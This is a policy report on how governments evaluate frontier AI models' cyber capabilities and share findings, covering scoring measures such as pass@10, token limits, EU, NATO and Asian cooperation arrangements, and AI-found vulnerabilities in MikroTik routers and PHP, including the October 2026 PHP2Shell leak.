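In the exercise, Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks between one and nine times in ten. Each of these tasks adds between 0.1 and 0.9 to the total under average success, but a full point under pass@10. Switching from average success to pass@10 would therefore raise Model E's InterCode score by between 5 and 44 percentage points, and Model F's by between 6 and 51.

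Results published in 2026 include both average success rates and counts of challenges solved at least once. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. UK AISI says its puzzle scores are averages over ten runs for older models and five for newer ones. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which could appear in a table as 30% if the table shows average success or 100% if it counts any success.

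The network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* tells testers to choose a measure that fits their purpose and to state how they combined the attempts, but it does not settle which measure countries should use. Two countries could both follow this advice and still publish scores that nobody can compare. The document's advice to keep full records of every run is more helpful, because if one institute shares the result of each attempt, another can calculate whichever measure it needs.

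### Whether the findings still hold

Model E and Model F were weak by the standards of late 2026, and the finding about tokens applies less well to newer models. Seah and colleagues had warned that it might not apply to stronger models. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

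*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on cyber puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. One of them, OpenAI's o3, was released in April 2025, before the results of the joint exercise were published. The early levelling off in that exercise may therefore have been due as much to the two open models and their harness as to the state of AI at the time. When a model's memory filled up, the harness in the later study summarised the model's earlier work so that it could keep going for longer.

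Countries that use different token limits could now reach very different conclusions about the same models. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the strongest models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about two hours when the limit is 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it is 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the standard limit in the joint exercise.

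If the exercise were repeated exactly with GPT-6.2 Astra, success might still level off early, but for a different reason. Model E stopped improving because it was stuck, while a strong model stops improving on easy puzzles because it has solved them, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly did with AISI's own suite. Both produce a flat line on a chart, so testers also have to check how high the score is.

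The finding about five attempts doesn't apply to cyber ranges either. Averaging over 79 puzzles reduces much of the random variation, but a range is a single long task. If a model's true success rate on a range is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points after five runs and 16 after ten, so the extra runs still help.

Larger tests would not cost governments much. AISI's average puzzle run cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at all 119 tasks in the joint exercise would cost about $12,000 per model. Ten GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700 at the median price per run. Time and access are bigger obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and AISI had the model for only about a week before its release.

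The exercise's general advice has remained useful longer than its numbers. It recommended running quick trials to find good settings for each model, setting the token limit beyond the point where success levels off, and checking that every task is solvable. Even AISI, which had led the exercise, found the third recommendation hard to follow, as the faulty instructions in its July 2026 incident showed. The network's guidance from the same month also recommends switching off internet access when a test does not need it, although the stated reason is to stop models from looking up answers.

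### No fourth exercise so far

By early December 2026, the network had not publicly reported a fourth joint exercise. Members discussed the difficulties of testing agents at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Its first guidance document leaves tests of agents out of its scope, though it says that much of its advice applies to them. Nearly all serious cyber tests are tests of agents, so the countries still lack agreed rules for the tests that matter most to cyber agencies.

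Members also have not agreed on how much to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as a question left open after the San Diego meeting. The Canadian institute has since proposed that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Publishing test tasks can help attackers and let developers train on the answers, accidentally or deliberately. But another country can't repeat a test without the tasks. Governments could exchange them privately, as they do with threat reports, but the network's ten members may not all trust one another enough.

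Institutes would also need permission to share the strongest closed models before testing them jointly. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 at its release, so the network's other members outside the United States lacked access too. AISI was testing the latest models again by October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but that restored access for only one member of the network.

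Open-weight models avoid this problem, and they are more interesting to test now that the best are only months behind closed ones. The network could repeat the 2025 exercise on such a model without asking the US government or any developer.

### From the network to cyber agencies

No public document describes a way for the network's results to reach cyber agencies. The third exercise gave those agencies little to act on anyway, because defenders cannot prepare for a model identified only as "Model E". The exercise was of immediate value to the people who design tests.

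Most documented links between AI institutes and other government agencies are within a single country. In the UK, the NCSC works directly with AISI. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, and that the NCSC helped it strengthen its security before most testing resumed around the start of October. In the United States, CAISI leads the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. It brings together staff from across the government to test models, and by May 2026 it included more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. CAISI could share anything useful it learned from the network with the taskforce.

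The closest thing to an international route is the AI security partnership between two members, the UK and Canada, which they renewed on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says that they will exchange information on the abilities of frontier models, use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and explore coordinated evaluations between their institutes. AISI could then send Canada findings too sensitive to publish, under the same kind of protection as a threat report. The announcement does not say which Canadian agencies would receive them, and the two countries have announced no joint results.

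Sharing secret reports through the Five Eyes would leave out Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the network's other members outside that alliance. New Zealand's cyber agency could receive the reports, but no New Zealand institute takes part in the network's work on how to test the models.

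## How cooperation works in Europe, NATO, Asia and worldwide

Countries outside the Five Eyes have their own arrangements for sharing cyber information, most of which also predate frontier AI. The European Union's are the easiest to follow because published laws and recommendations set out who should inform whom. Unlike the British and American testers, the EU can also legally require a developer to give it access to a model.

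### The EU's cyber bodies

Each EU country has its own cyber agency and is responsible for its own incidents. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes three levels of cooperation between them. At the technical level, national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which examine attacks and help victims recover, exchange details through the CSIRTs network. At the operational level, officials who manage national cyber crises work together in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, which links the technical teams to ministers. At the political level, ministers coordinate through the Council.

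ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat for both networks, organises exercises and receives information about significant cross-border incidents. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, belongs to the CSIRTs network, so it can pass what it learns from an attack on the European Commission directly to the national teams.

Suppose the faulty login program from the earlier example let an attacker into one Dutch and one Belgian water utility. The Dutch team could send the attacker's addresses to the Belgian team through the CSIRTs network the same day. If the attacker then stopped the pumps in both countries, the attack would count as a "large-scale cybersecurity incident", which is one that exceeds a country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two countries. EU-CyCLONe would then support the joint response.

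Everyday sharing in both networks is voluntary. Members use the Traffic Light Protocol for sensitive information. Separate binding rules cover classified material, so a classified Dutch report could face much the same delays as an American one.

These definitions cover incidents, and a new model that can break into hardened networks does not count as one until someone misuses it. Both networks nevertheless commented on a paper on frontier AI by ENISA (2026). According to the paper's version history, ENISA finished an internal draft on 4 May, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and sent it to the networks on 8 May. ENISA added their comments over the following month, made its last edits on 18 and 19 June and published the paper in July. While the draft was circulating, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and then had to switch it off.

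ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, a longer delay than the four to seven months AISI measured for earlier models. It also doubted that national authorities could handle the consequences. New EU rules oblige more organisations to report incidents just as AI is likely to cause more of them. If many serious reports arrive at once, all above the legal threshold, the authorities will have to decide which to deal with first, and ENISA left open how they should do so.

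### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyber offence, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

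The AI Office can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI, by contrast, had no legal remedy when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first.

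The AI Office has fewer people to use these powers than AISI has for voluntary model testing. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Access to a model is of limited use without people who can build tests such as Zero Energy. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market also gives it little influence over a model supplied only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 was for a few days in June.

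### The code of practice

Most of the relevant developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to evaluate their models, including through qualified independent evaluators, and to give the AI Office any reports from these evaluators with their own "Model Report". Under the code, a model includes its versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot judge the risk only from the filtered product it sells. One safety measure the code suggests is releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

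Under the code, the AI Office should therefore learn that a model can write zero-day exploits even if nobody has used it to do so. California's law doesn't treat that discovery as an incident. When harm has already happened, the code sets deadlines that depend on the type of damage.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
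| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model caused the harm. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. The first report must describe the chain of events and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

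A case like the espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025, and made public two months later, would probably have to be reported within five days. A near miss alone does not require a report. The AISI incident of July 2026 caused no known harm, so it might not have to be reported under either the code or Californian law. Developers also can't report attacks they never see, which include most attacks that use open-weight models.

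### Between the AI side and the cyber side

Under the code, developers report incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the national authorities responsible for the AI Act. The reporting rules do not mention the CSIRTs network, EU-CyCLONe or CERT-EU. Suppose an attacker used a closed model to wreck the control system of a Danish power station. Within two days of learning of this, the developer would tell the AI Office which model the attacker had used and how. The power company would tell the Danish cyber authorities what had happened on its network. The code does not make anyone responsible for combining the two reports.

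Officials can still do so informally, and the two sides have several links. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that department's cybersecurity unit, according to Agence Europe. CERT-EU supports the Commission in EU-CyCLONe. In its action plan of 7 July 2026, the European Commission also encouraged national cyber authorities to assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure together. They would do this through the NIS Cooperation Group, their policy forum, working "as appropriate" with the AI Board, where governments coordinate on the AI Act. These assessments could improve planning, but they would be too slow for warning a power company about an attack under way.

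The action plan includes two new places to test models. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to try models on defensive tasks and in cyber ranges. Participants bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, and ENISA combines the results. From 2027, the Commission will also support an EU centre for evaluating the risks of models, including cyber risks. By then, open-weight models may already be catching up with GPT-6.2 Astra.

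The Commission keeps the platform separate from evaluations under the AI Act, because judging whether a model is useful to defenders takes different skills from judging how dangerous it is. But the same test run can show both. If a utility finds that a model can get through a copy of its network, the AI Office would want to know, but the plan does not provide for ENISA to tell it.

The Commission is also writing guidance on how developers should give European organisations access to models with strong cyber abilities. ENISA and other European authorities got restricted access to Mythos only after "intense lobbying by Brussels", according to Euronews (2026), and the Commission complained that developers' selection procedures often lacked transparency. The guidance will propose criteria for access, ask for early notice of restricted programmes and plan for cases where a developer or foreign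 government cuts off access, as happened in June. It will not create new obligations, so a developer will have to let the AI Office examine a model when the law requires it but can still refuse access to other European organisations, such as a Polish hospital that wants to check its own network.

### NATO's agency and the Tallinn centre

NATO's Communications and Information Agency uses OpenAI's models to help protect the alliance's networks. It also helps run exercises. For Cyber Coalition 2026, the NATO Cyber Security Centre wrote the simulated malware and supplied a platform for sharing threat intelligence, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026).

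The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), in Tallinn, does research and training. Its largest exercise, Locked Shields, involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 countries in 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The centre also runs Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise in which military commanders and technical specialists practise both attack and defence. In 2025, members of the Maryland National Guard and their Estonian partners used AI-driven cyber tools in Crossed Swords, according to DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026).

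AI had a larger part in the next edition, held from 2 to 6 November 2026 with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige (2026) in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the centre integrated AI agents into its training in offensive operations. In a new training stream, participants used OpenAI's Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations. They then worked alongside the agents, with an emphasis on keeping humans in control, according to OpenAI.

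This kind of exercise can show specialists from countries without a large AI institute what agents can do. It is less useful for measuring models, because OpenAI supplied the tool and its account of the exercise gives no success rates or comparison of the agents with human teams.

NATO's main cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, did not use AI in 2026. About 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries spent seven days defending simulated versions of their own countries' power grids, military networks and satellite links, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told the newspaper that the exercise did not use AI "at the moment". The planners had concerns about security and ethics.

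The exercise ended on 4 December, the same week that AISI published its Zero Energy results and Canada disclosed attacks that appeared to involve AI. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said that week that the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it could shrink to hours or even minutes. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes. That is a good result against NATO's own hackers, but it doesn't show how the team would do against hundreds of AI agents working at once.

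Attackers still use older methods, however. Ellermann-Kingombe also cited a December 2025 attack on Polish energy facilities that took about nine months to prepare, according to UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. An exercise with human attackers is still good practice for defending against such a campaign.

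The EU and NATO share most of their members, but Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong only to the EU. The Council of the European Union wants the two organisations to share more information in a cyber crisis, "where possible" through inclusive and reciprocal arrangements. The European Commission plans more exchanges with NATO on frontier AI, partly through a future NATO centre of excellence on the subject.

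### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore, Japan and South Korea, the three Asian countries with the closest documented ties to this work, have no shared structure like the EU's, and their cyber agencies are set up differently. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is a civilian body, and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister. South Korea's arrangement is the closest of the three to that of most Five Eyes countries, because its National Intelligence Service protects government networks. The Korea Internet & Security Agency deals with private companies.

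All three countries endorsed the UK- and US-led 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, and all three belong to the International Network, which tests models jointly. They can also act without waiting for the Five Eyes. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, eight days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and more than two months before the Five Eyes agencies' joint statement.

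Japan and South Korea also train with NATO. Both took part in Cyber Coalition 2025, along with the EU and five other partner countries, according to Janes. The exercise lets their specialists practise sharing information with American, British and Canadian teams in a centre accredited to handle material up to NATO Secret.

Taking part does not give them access to Five Eyes intelligence, and they still need the originating agency's permission for each secret report. The FBI's November warning about ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions drew on published company research, so it does not show that the United States and South Korea had exchanged any information.

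### The G7, the UN, the G20 and China

The G7 includes three Five Eyes countries as well as France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the EU also takes part. The European Commission wants the G7's working groups on digital technology and cybersecurity to reach a common understanding of the cyber risks of advanced AI, and to cooperate on standards and on evaluating models. It has also asked the G7 members to help secure open-source software. The members have not necessarily accepted these proposals.

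The Commission promises only to "continue engaging" in the UN. Because almost every country is a member, the UN is a difficult place to discuss how a particular model breaks into networks. It is better suited to simple emergency contact, and since 2024 it has kept a directory of officials whom governments can call about a serious cyber incident.

The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that AI had reached a "tipping point", pledged to put it at the top of the G20's agenda and hoped for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post. The G20 is small enough to negotiate and includes both the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all the strongest models. The presidency lets the UK set the agenda, but the UK can't make other members accept an agreement. Three months ago, Burnham's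 government had difficulty getting models from its closest ally.

China is a member of the UN and the G20 but not of the EU, NATO, the G7 or the International Network. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each side published its own account afterwards. Neither the G20 nor such talks give cyber agencies a working channel, which would need named contacts and agreed rules on what to report.

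Cyber agencies would benefit from such a channel because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose models from DeepSeek. A few weeks' notice before a release would help defenders everywhere. The AI Act may partly substitute for a channel, because any company that puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market, including a Chinese one, must notify the Commission. If the company complied, this would give the AI Office a link to it, but not to the Chinese government.

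### A small group or a wide one

The US government has acted most clearly on the belief that few should know about models' cyber capabilities. It classified its cyber benchmark, arranged for American officials to get new models first, and asked developers to withhold them from AISI for a time. The UK and Canada also chose to share their sensitive findings about models through Five Eyes channels. A small group with long experience of handling each other's secrets is less likely to leak, and has fewer members to consult before it acts.

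The European Commission makes the main argument for wider cooperation, which is that models, software supply chains and open-source projects cross borders, so a model released in one country can endanger critical infrastructure in many others. A patch also protects more people if every country installs it. Beata Nowicka of Poland's cyber command, drawing on her experience at Cyber Coalition, told The Irish Times that "there's no way you can solve all the issues on your own".

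The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of information, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each member of a group has a 1% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others. With n members, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of leaking the secret is about 5% for a group of five and 24% for a group of 27, the number of EU countries. If a new attack tool is equally likely to appear first in any of 40 countries, the group of five has a 12.5% chance of containing the first victim, and the group of 27 has a 67.5% chance. The larger group is about five times as likely both to leak the secret and to see the attack first.

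These numbers are invented, and the Five Eyes would do better than 12.5% because attackers often target the United States. But the risks and benefits of sharing depend on the information. A leak does great damage if it reveals an unpatched vulnerability, a way around a model's safeguards or a server that an agency is secretly watching, but much less if it reveals signs of an attack that victims can already see in their own records. Test results such as "this model can take over a hardened network from inside" also lose little value when they spread, if the testers leave out the method.

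The claim that small groups are faster is harder to support from the public record on frontier AI. Single agencies were quickest. Australia published its note two days after the Mythos announcement, Singapore followed after eight days, and CERT-EU published *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* on 21 April. ENISA, which consulted networks covering 27 countries, finished editing its paper on 19 June, three days before the six Five Eyes agencies issued their statement. The Five Eyes may have exchanged secret warnings much earlier, and the two documents differ in length and detail. Still, ENISA's wider consultation did not make it noticeably slower than the Five Eyes, whose five member countries have shared intelligence for decades.

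Even the European Commission does not want to share with everyone. It refers to "like-minded partners" and plans security criteria for anyone who gets access to a strong model through its guidance. India and Brazil use the same browsers and operating systems as the Five Eyes countries, so they would need the same patches on the same day, even if Brussels or Washington did not consider them like-minded.

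## How vulnerabilities found by AI are reported across borders

A patch protects every country that uses the software, provided people can install it before attackers learn of the flaw. The usual way to achieve this is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, and both keep it secret until the maker has a patch ready. The practice is older than frontier AI and rests mostly on custom. AI models strain it because they find more flaws than many makers can repair, and attackers with similar models may find the same flaws before the patches are ready.

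### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher in Denmark uses an AI model to examine the water utilities' login program before any criminal has noticed its missing check. The model flags the password-reset page and nine other suspicious places. The researcher installs a test copy, sends a reset request without a code and gets in. The researcher finds no flaw in the other nine places, so the Canadian company that makes the program privately receives one report, with a short demonstration of the password-reset flaw.

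The software's maker confirms the flaw and decides when to publish. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls a private report a head start and tells maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, that they set the timeline. Finders often set their own deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker cannot ignore them indefinitely.

The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so that a Japanese warning and a Canadian patch note can refer to the same flaw. Some makers assign their own numbers. Others rely on GitHub, where some reports now wait weeks for review, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). The maker then writes and tests the patch. If other companies package or resell the program, they receive the patch early under an embargo, a promise to release nothing before an agreed hour. At that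 hour, everyone publishes the patch, the number and a description.

A national agency can act as go-between when the person who finds a flaw cannot reach the product's maker, or when the flaw affects products from several companies. EU law requires each member country to name a response team for this role. If the maker is Canadian, for example, the Danish team could ask the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to find the right person at the company. The two agencies could also tell partners abroad that an urgent update for the program will come on Thursday, without describing the flaw. A utility could then schedule an outage to install the update, and attackers would learn little if the message leaked.

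The EU has made some of this reporting compulsory. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required product makers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. They report through a single platform, according to guidance on the Act from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. One national team and ENISA receive the report, and the national team normally passes it to the other EU countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this for security reasons. The requirement does not cover flaws that a model has found but nobody has exploited, so reporting those is still voluntary.

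### Six flaws in MikroTik routers

In September 2026 CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, acted as both finder and go-between for six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Two of them together let an attacker take full control of a router without logging in, if the router accepted remote logins from the internet.

CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) says the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI agent built and reset test routers, compared software versions and wrote scripts to check for flaws. It worked especially well when the researchers had it test what happened if one stage of a connection was missing, repeated or out of order. The missing code in the login program is this kind of mistake. The researchers still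 had to confirm each suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system and reproduce it on a clean machine. They found that preparing the lab, choosing where to look, ruling out false conclusions and documenting the impact took the most work.

Attackers were combining the two flaws by 2 September, one day before MikroTik released patched versions, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). They may have found the flaws themselves, perhaps with an AI model, or learned of them from a leak. After the release, other people compared the old and new versions and worked out some of the bugs, so CERT Polska published its warning sooner than planned but left out exploit code. For the first time, MikroTik sent an alert to the phones of everyone who had its app.

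Other countries quickly repeated the Polish warning. ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) relayed it on 7 September, and NCSC Ireland issued a notice marked TLP:CLEAR that linked to the Polish pages. Both notices came after the patch, so they don't show whether Poland had warned either country privately. The EU's reporting duty started nine days after the first known attacks. If it had already applied, MikroTik would have had a day to report the attacks, and other EU countries might have learned of them before the Polish warning.

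### Why checking and repair may become the bottleneck

Mozilla's figures for its Firefox browser show how fast discovery has grown. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws that led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). The Firefox team had been working around the clock since February, and Mozilla delivers updates directly to its users, a combination of advantages that few software makers have.

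Defenders will have to keep searching for defects as software changes. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That might be true of a program that never changed. But one of the critical flaws fixed in November in the programming language PHP affects versions 8.3 to 8.5 and not the older 8.2, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*, so it probably arrived with newer code.

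PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, yet a small group of volunteers and contractors handles reports of its flaws. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois, a member of the group, writes that AI has made reports much easier to write, and that a false report takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The group uses an OpenAI model to sort and check reports, but a person makes every decision, and the group has a backlog.

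If each published vulnerability came from one report, the PHP team finished about eight reports a week. If 12 arrived each week, 104 would be waiting after six months, and a new report would wait 13 weeks for its turn. If a better model raised arrivals by a third, to 16 a week, the backlog after six months would be 208 and the wait would double to 26 weeks. Attackers can find the same flaw at any point during the wait.

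Finders can reduce this load by checking their results. In the ENISA and CERT-EU review of 27 software projects in November 2026, maintainers confirmed about 84 (95%) of the 88 potential issues they assessed. The PHP team rejected about seven in every eight reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, because PHP accepts reports from anyone while the agencies chose which projects to review. The 95% also excludes issues that maintainers had not yet assessed. Even so, the review suggests that false alarms need not overwhelm maintainers. Every confirmed issue still needs a repair, so a high confirmation rate does not shorten that step.

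A fix can exist for weeks before it reaches users. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, added a fix for a flaw called Copy Fail on 1 April 2026. When the flaw became public on 29 April, along with a working exploit, none of the companies and projects that package Linux for users had shipped the fix, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisories*. The Cyber Resilience Act could also add to the work of open-source maintainers, because it makes manufacturers send their fixes back to open-source projects. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* warns that maintainers could receive thousands of proposed fixes for the same flaw at once.

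CERT-EU has also issued more advisories, with eight in the first half of 2026 and 14 between July and 18 November. The rise is consistent with a large increase in vulnerabilities found by AI, but most of the advisories don't mention how the flaw was found.

CERT-EU also cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an average of seven days before disclosure, and concludes that exploitation typically comes before a patch exists. The average alone does not prove this. If attackers exploited one flaw 100 days early and nine others three days after their patches came out, the average would still be about minus seven days, but users who patched within three days would have been protected against nine of the ten.

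### The PHP leak of October 2026

The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell tested coordination on a much larger scale. In the more serious one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on a web server without logging in.

A PHP developer found the first signs of the problem in 2024, before AI found it, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each proposal would have broken existing programs, created new weaknesses or forced changes on other developers. Work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, called the delay "a structural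 failure".

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a working attack on PHP. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. AI models had made a theoretical problem urgent, and fixing it became the PHP Foundation's top priority. The foundation planned to release the patches on 22 October and gave them in advance to companies that package PHP. That schedule then broke down, according to the foundation's account as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

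| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming patches and moves them to 14:00 the next day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, releases repaired copies of PHP |
| 21 October, about 13:30 | PHP releases the patches |

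One of the leaks began when a self-employed consultant, who didn't know the warning was meant to be secret, posted the CVE numbers on a forum to help others prepare. A contact had told the consultant there was no embargo, having heard the same from someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The post also overstated the severity, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reported.

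Chainguard deliberately released its fix early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying he had talked to several other researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could compare the repaired copies with the old ones while most users still had no patch. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* extends the objection to companies that filter web traffic, since attackers can probe a new filter to learn what it blocks. Fastly sells such filtering and criticises another provider for acting early, but the technical point is sound. However, Calif's video had been out for almost 12 hours when Chainguard acted, so secrecy already offered less protection.

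### What the agencies did

Before the patches came out, CERT-EU and the UK's NCSC told organisations to prepare. The NSA also gave a warning, but only shortly before the patches, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. CERT-EU suggested taking websites offline if their owners could not patch immediately, and the NSA and CISA gave similar advice.

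Governments widely followed it. The Netherlands took down its digital identity system, France its prefecture websites and Finland several public services, according to MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* also lists the Wikimedia Foundation, the Port of Rotterdam and services of Japan's Finance Ministry as having gone offline. The shutdowns made the agencies' advice harder to find. Australia's ASD took down cyber.gov.au, which carried its guidance on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and the Dutch cyber agency's site went offline before the patch, according to Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026).

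Amazon traced an attempt to exploit the flaw on one of its decoy servers to 17 October, three days before the leak, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. As of 21 October, CISA had seen no exploitation, but on 26 October it listed the flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to patch them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

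About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. The exploits were hard to use on real servers, partly because operating systems place programs at random positions in memory. But the count of break-ins may be too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that one variant left little evidence because it let an attacker read passwords from a server's memory without installing anything. It also describes an intruder who used PHP2Shell to enter a network affiliated with the US government and then tried passwords on every account. The agencies had to decide before anyone knew how reliable the exploits would be, and nobody can count the attacks that the shutdowns prevented.

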